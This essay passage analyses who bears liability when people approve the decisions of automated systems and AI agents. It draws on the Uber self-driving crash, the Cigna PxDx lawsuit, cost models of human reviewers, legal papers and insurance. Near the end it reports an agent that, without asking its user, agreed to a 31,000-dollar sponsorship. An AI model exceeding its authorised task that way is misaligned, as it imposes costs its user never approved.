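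Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the collision.

Vasquez therefore had more control than the idea of a moral crumple zone suggests. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. According to the NTSB's figures, she would have had more than an instant to respond if she had been watching the road.

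Uber had removed safeguards that might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere. In simulations of 20 variations of the crash, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to test more cars.

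Uber had some warning that operators were using their phones. Cameras filmed the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 who had broken its phone policy. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. The division running the tests had no dedicated safety manager.

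The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The NTSB describes prolonged distraction like Vasquez's as a typical effect of complacency. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Her attention didn't drift gradually that evening, since the show was already playing when the trip began. But she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, which may have persuaded her that she didn't need to watch.

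The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors had to decide separately whether anyone had committed a crime. Fortune (2019) reports that a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended further investigation of Vasquez. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide and later accepted a guilty plea to endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, but did not set the amount.

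Htin argues that Vasquez became a "liability sponge" that excused the failures in the system's design. This is about right for criminal liability, but wrong about the consequences for Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family, stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and monitored the driver's attention in real time. Having Vasquez in the car may have reduced Uber's losses, but it didn't prevent all of them.

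Vasquez was monitoring the car and never approved its course. A clerk who approves a payment may be easier to blame, because the company has a record of the clerk approving that specific payment.

### When other people bear the loss

Uber paid Herzberg's family, but many people harmed by an automated decision never sue, and some never find out why they lost money. In the decision model, *s* is the share of the remaining loss that the firm bears after a person has approved the action. If *s* is low enough, a firm can profit from an agent that does more harm than good.

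With a reviewer who stops only 30% of the bad payments, the invoice agent makes a total loss of $2 per payment, because an expected loss of $3.50 remains after the review. If the firm bears 30% of that $3.50, its share is $1.05. The agent saves the firm $2 and the review costs $0.50, so the firm gains

2 − 0.50 − 1.05 = $0.45.

The firm gains $0.45 per payment, while other people lose $2.45. The firm will use the agent as long as it bears less than about 43% of the remaining loss.

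If the firm bore the whole loss without sign-off, it would lose $3 per payment. Adding a reviewer therefore improves its result by $3.45, and the firm could truthfully say that human review made its agent profitable. But only $1 of the improvement comes from catching errors, after the reviewer's pay. The other $2.45 comes from shifting losses.

Shifting losses also gives the firm less reason to pay for better review. Suppose the firm could instead hire a careful reviewer who costs $1.50 per payment and stops 95% of bad payments.

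| Reviewer | Cost per payment | Bad payments stopped | Firm's gain if it bears 30% of the remaining loss | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $0.50 | 30% | $0.45 | −$2.00 |
| Careful | $1.50 | 95% | $0.43 | +$0.25 |

With the careful reviewer, the total is a gain of $0.25 instead of a loss of $2, but the firm earns slightly more with the cheap one. If the firm had to bear the whole loss, it would hire the careful reviewer.

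### The case against Cigna

A lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna tests whether a company can rely on an approval that takes about a second. It concerns PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which Cigna uses to decide whether certain tests and treatments were medically necessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) quoted a former company doctor as saying "We literally click and submit" and reported that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files.

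Several patients sued Cigna four months later. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed off denials in batches after PxDx had found a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

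Under the patients' health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He did not read the plans as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

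Drozd also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California law. Even before SB 1120, that law let only a physician or another competent licensed health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that if the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they couldn't even have overseen the algorithm.

At that stage of a case, a judge mostly takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling didn't find that Cigna had done what the patients allege. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd did dismiss the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx because they had no evidence to rebut Cigna's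 statement that it hadn't used PxDx on their bills.

The other three could continue with claims that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to act in plan members' interests and had engaged in unfair competition under California law.

Cigna rejects the patients' description of PxDx. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", that the review denies nobody care because it happens only after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies a claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

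The timing matters because an unexpected bill is usually less serious than a missed treatment. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less, because Drozd's reasoning was about who made the decision. It would apply equally to a simple list of approved treatments for each diagnosis if the list determined the outcome and a doctor only clicked to sign off.

A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff from the case, leaving two. Later that month, the two sides told the court in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the patients to file their arguments for a class action, which would let them represent other members. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

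If the allegations are true, sign-off in name only has created liability for Cigna. Its plans promised a doctor's decision, so a one-second approval is evidence that it broke the promise. A company that openly let software decide would not have broken that promise, though in California it would still have broken the law. Any company that uses human review to reassure customers runs a similar risk. For example, a bank that advertised its bankers' involvement but had them click through an AI's recommendations could face a similar lawsuit.

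How much of the loss the company bears depends largely on whether the patients may sue as a class. One of the original plaintiffs had a bill of $198, too small to justify a lawsuit by itself, although the court later found that PxDx had not handled her claim. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial. If hardly anyone challenges a company's decisions, the company bears little of the loss even when its sign-off has no legal value.

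Suppose the firm with the cheap reviewer normally bears 30% of the remaining loss, but all of it if a court finds the review inadequate. By the model's rough estimate, the invoice agent stops being profitable once the chance of such a finding exceeds about 18%. Penalties and legal fees would lower that threshold.

### How the law might treat approval of an agent's actions

PxDx isn't an autonomous agent. Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, reports that there appears to be no court case directly about liability for autonomous agents. The magazine describes two recent attempts to clarify the law. In May 2026, IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind the voluntary framework for agents, published a discussion paper on legal responsibility for them. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, published a legal statement on how the private law of England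 and Wales applies to harm caused by AI in general.

The Singapore paper reaches no firm conclusions, and the UK statement isn't binding. Solicitors Journal mentions no rule in either that frees a company from liability because a person approved an agent's action. Both documents treat contract and negligence law as able to deal with many cases involving agents, with some adaptation.

The parties to a contract can agree beforehand who will bear a loss. For example, the provider of an invoice agent could make its customers responsible for every payment their staff approve. Such a term can protect the provider from claims by its customers, but it can't normally stop outsiders from suing, because they never agreed to it. A supplier might sue, for instance, if the agent leaked the supplier's bank details.

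To succeed in a negligence claim, a claimant generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and foreseeably caused the loss. An approval could help the company show that it took reasonable care, but it should help very little if the reviewer had no real chance of noticing the error.

Htin applies the Learned Hand formula, under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the table above, the careful reviewer costs $1 more per payment than the cheap one and prevents $3.25 more in expected loss. A firm that kept the cheap reviewer would be negligent by this test and could owe the full loss.

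A court can apply the formula only if it can find out how many errors the reviewers catch. A firm that plants errors to test its reviewers will have that figure in its records, and a claimant's lawyers could ask for it. Some firms might therefore prefer not to test their reviewers, which would be bad for safety. Courts could discourage this by treating this failure as negligent too. Htin similarly proposes that a company should count as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities.

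**Vicarious liability.** An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. According to the UK statement, this doctrine is hard to apply directly to an AI system because the system isn't a legal person. But an employer may still be liable when an employee's use of AI causes harm. An employee's careless approval could therefore increase the company's exposure, by making it easier for a claimant to recover damages from the company than if the agent had acted alone.

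The Singapore paper also discusses strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm however careful they were. Some people worry that this would treat careful and careless companies alike and deter the use of agents. The first worry seems overstated, because a company with better reviewers would cause less harm and so pay less. The second is partly right, because although it is desirable to deter firms with cheap reviewers, strict liability could also deter the use of agents whose benefits go mostly to people outside the firm.

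The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its developers, as manufacturers, strictly liable, meaning that they are liable for damage from defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Approval may protect an agent's provider more than the company using the agent. According to Yao, California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. Courts will still have to divide responsibility between the developer and the user, and approvals could affect how they divide it.

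Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. The agent never asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship. If it had, and he had clicked "approve" before going to bed, the log would be evidence that he was responsible.

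Under such a rule, providers would have a reason to ask for approval often, even for actions the user can't properly judge. The prompts would slow the agent down and leave the user responsible for more of its mistakes. Providers that have stopped asking by default, as Anthropic has with Claude Code, would be giving up some protection from liability to make the agent faster.

In finance, regulators are less likely to accept an employee's approval as an excuse. Solicitors Journal quotes the Hong Kong Monetary Authority as warning that banks' boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". A bank could blame a junior employee who approved a bad trade, but its directors would still be accountable to the regulator.

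### What insurers could change

Htin argues that liability insurers are emerging as regulators of AI risk. They can charge less to firms that take precautions, which could include human approval, and they see accident data from many firms. Htin gives no example of an insurance policy that requires human approval or excludes losses caused by agents, so the argument does not establish that insurers now do either.

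Suppose an insurer covers all the losses that the invoice agent's reviewer misses. It must charge at least $3.50 per payment if the reviewer stops 30% of bad payments, but only $1 if the reviewer stops 80%. After paying $0.50 for the review, the firm can afford a premium of at most $1.50. If the insurer measures the catch rate and bases its premium on it, the firm can therefore afford the agent only with the better reviewer.

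An insurer that asked only whether a person approves each payment might charge both firms $1. Until the insurer noticed the mistake in its claims data, it would lose $2.50 per payment on the firm with the worse reviewer, and its insurance would help a harmful deployment go ahead.

Insurance matters most to firms that couldn't survive a large claim. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50,000 a year but has a one-in-200 chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. The expected loss is only $10,000, so a large company could run the agent without insurance. A small firm with $500,000 in assets might use it only with cover. The figures here are also invented:

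| What the insurer offers | Premium per year | Cost of sign-off per year | Small firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover with no approval condition | $15,000 | – | $35,000 |
| Cover only if a person approves each action | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| No cover for losses caused by agents | – | – | A cautious firm refuses the agent |

The approval condition increases breadth compared with no cover, because it lets the small firm use the agent. However, it reduces the agent's autonomy and costs the firm $15,000 a year compared with unconditional cover. If the agent saved only $25,000 a year, the condition would also stop the firm from using it.

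An exclusion wouldn't deter every small firm. The owners of this one can lose at most the $500,000 in the business, so their expected loss is only $2,500 a year. If they went ahead without cover and the $2 million loss happened, the firm would be liable for all of it, but the people harmed would be left at least $1.5 million short. Compulsory insurance would protect those people, but it would also let insurers decide which agents small firms can use.
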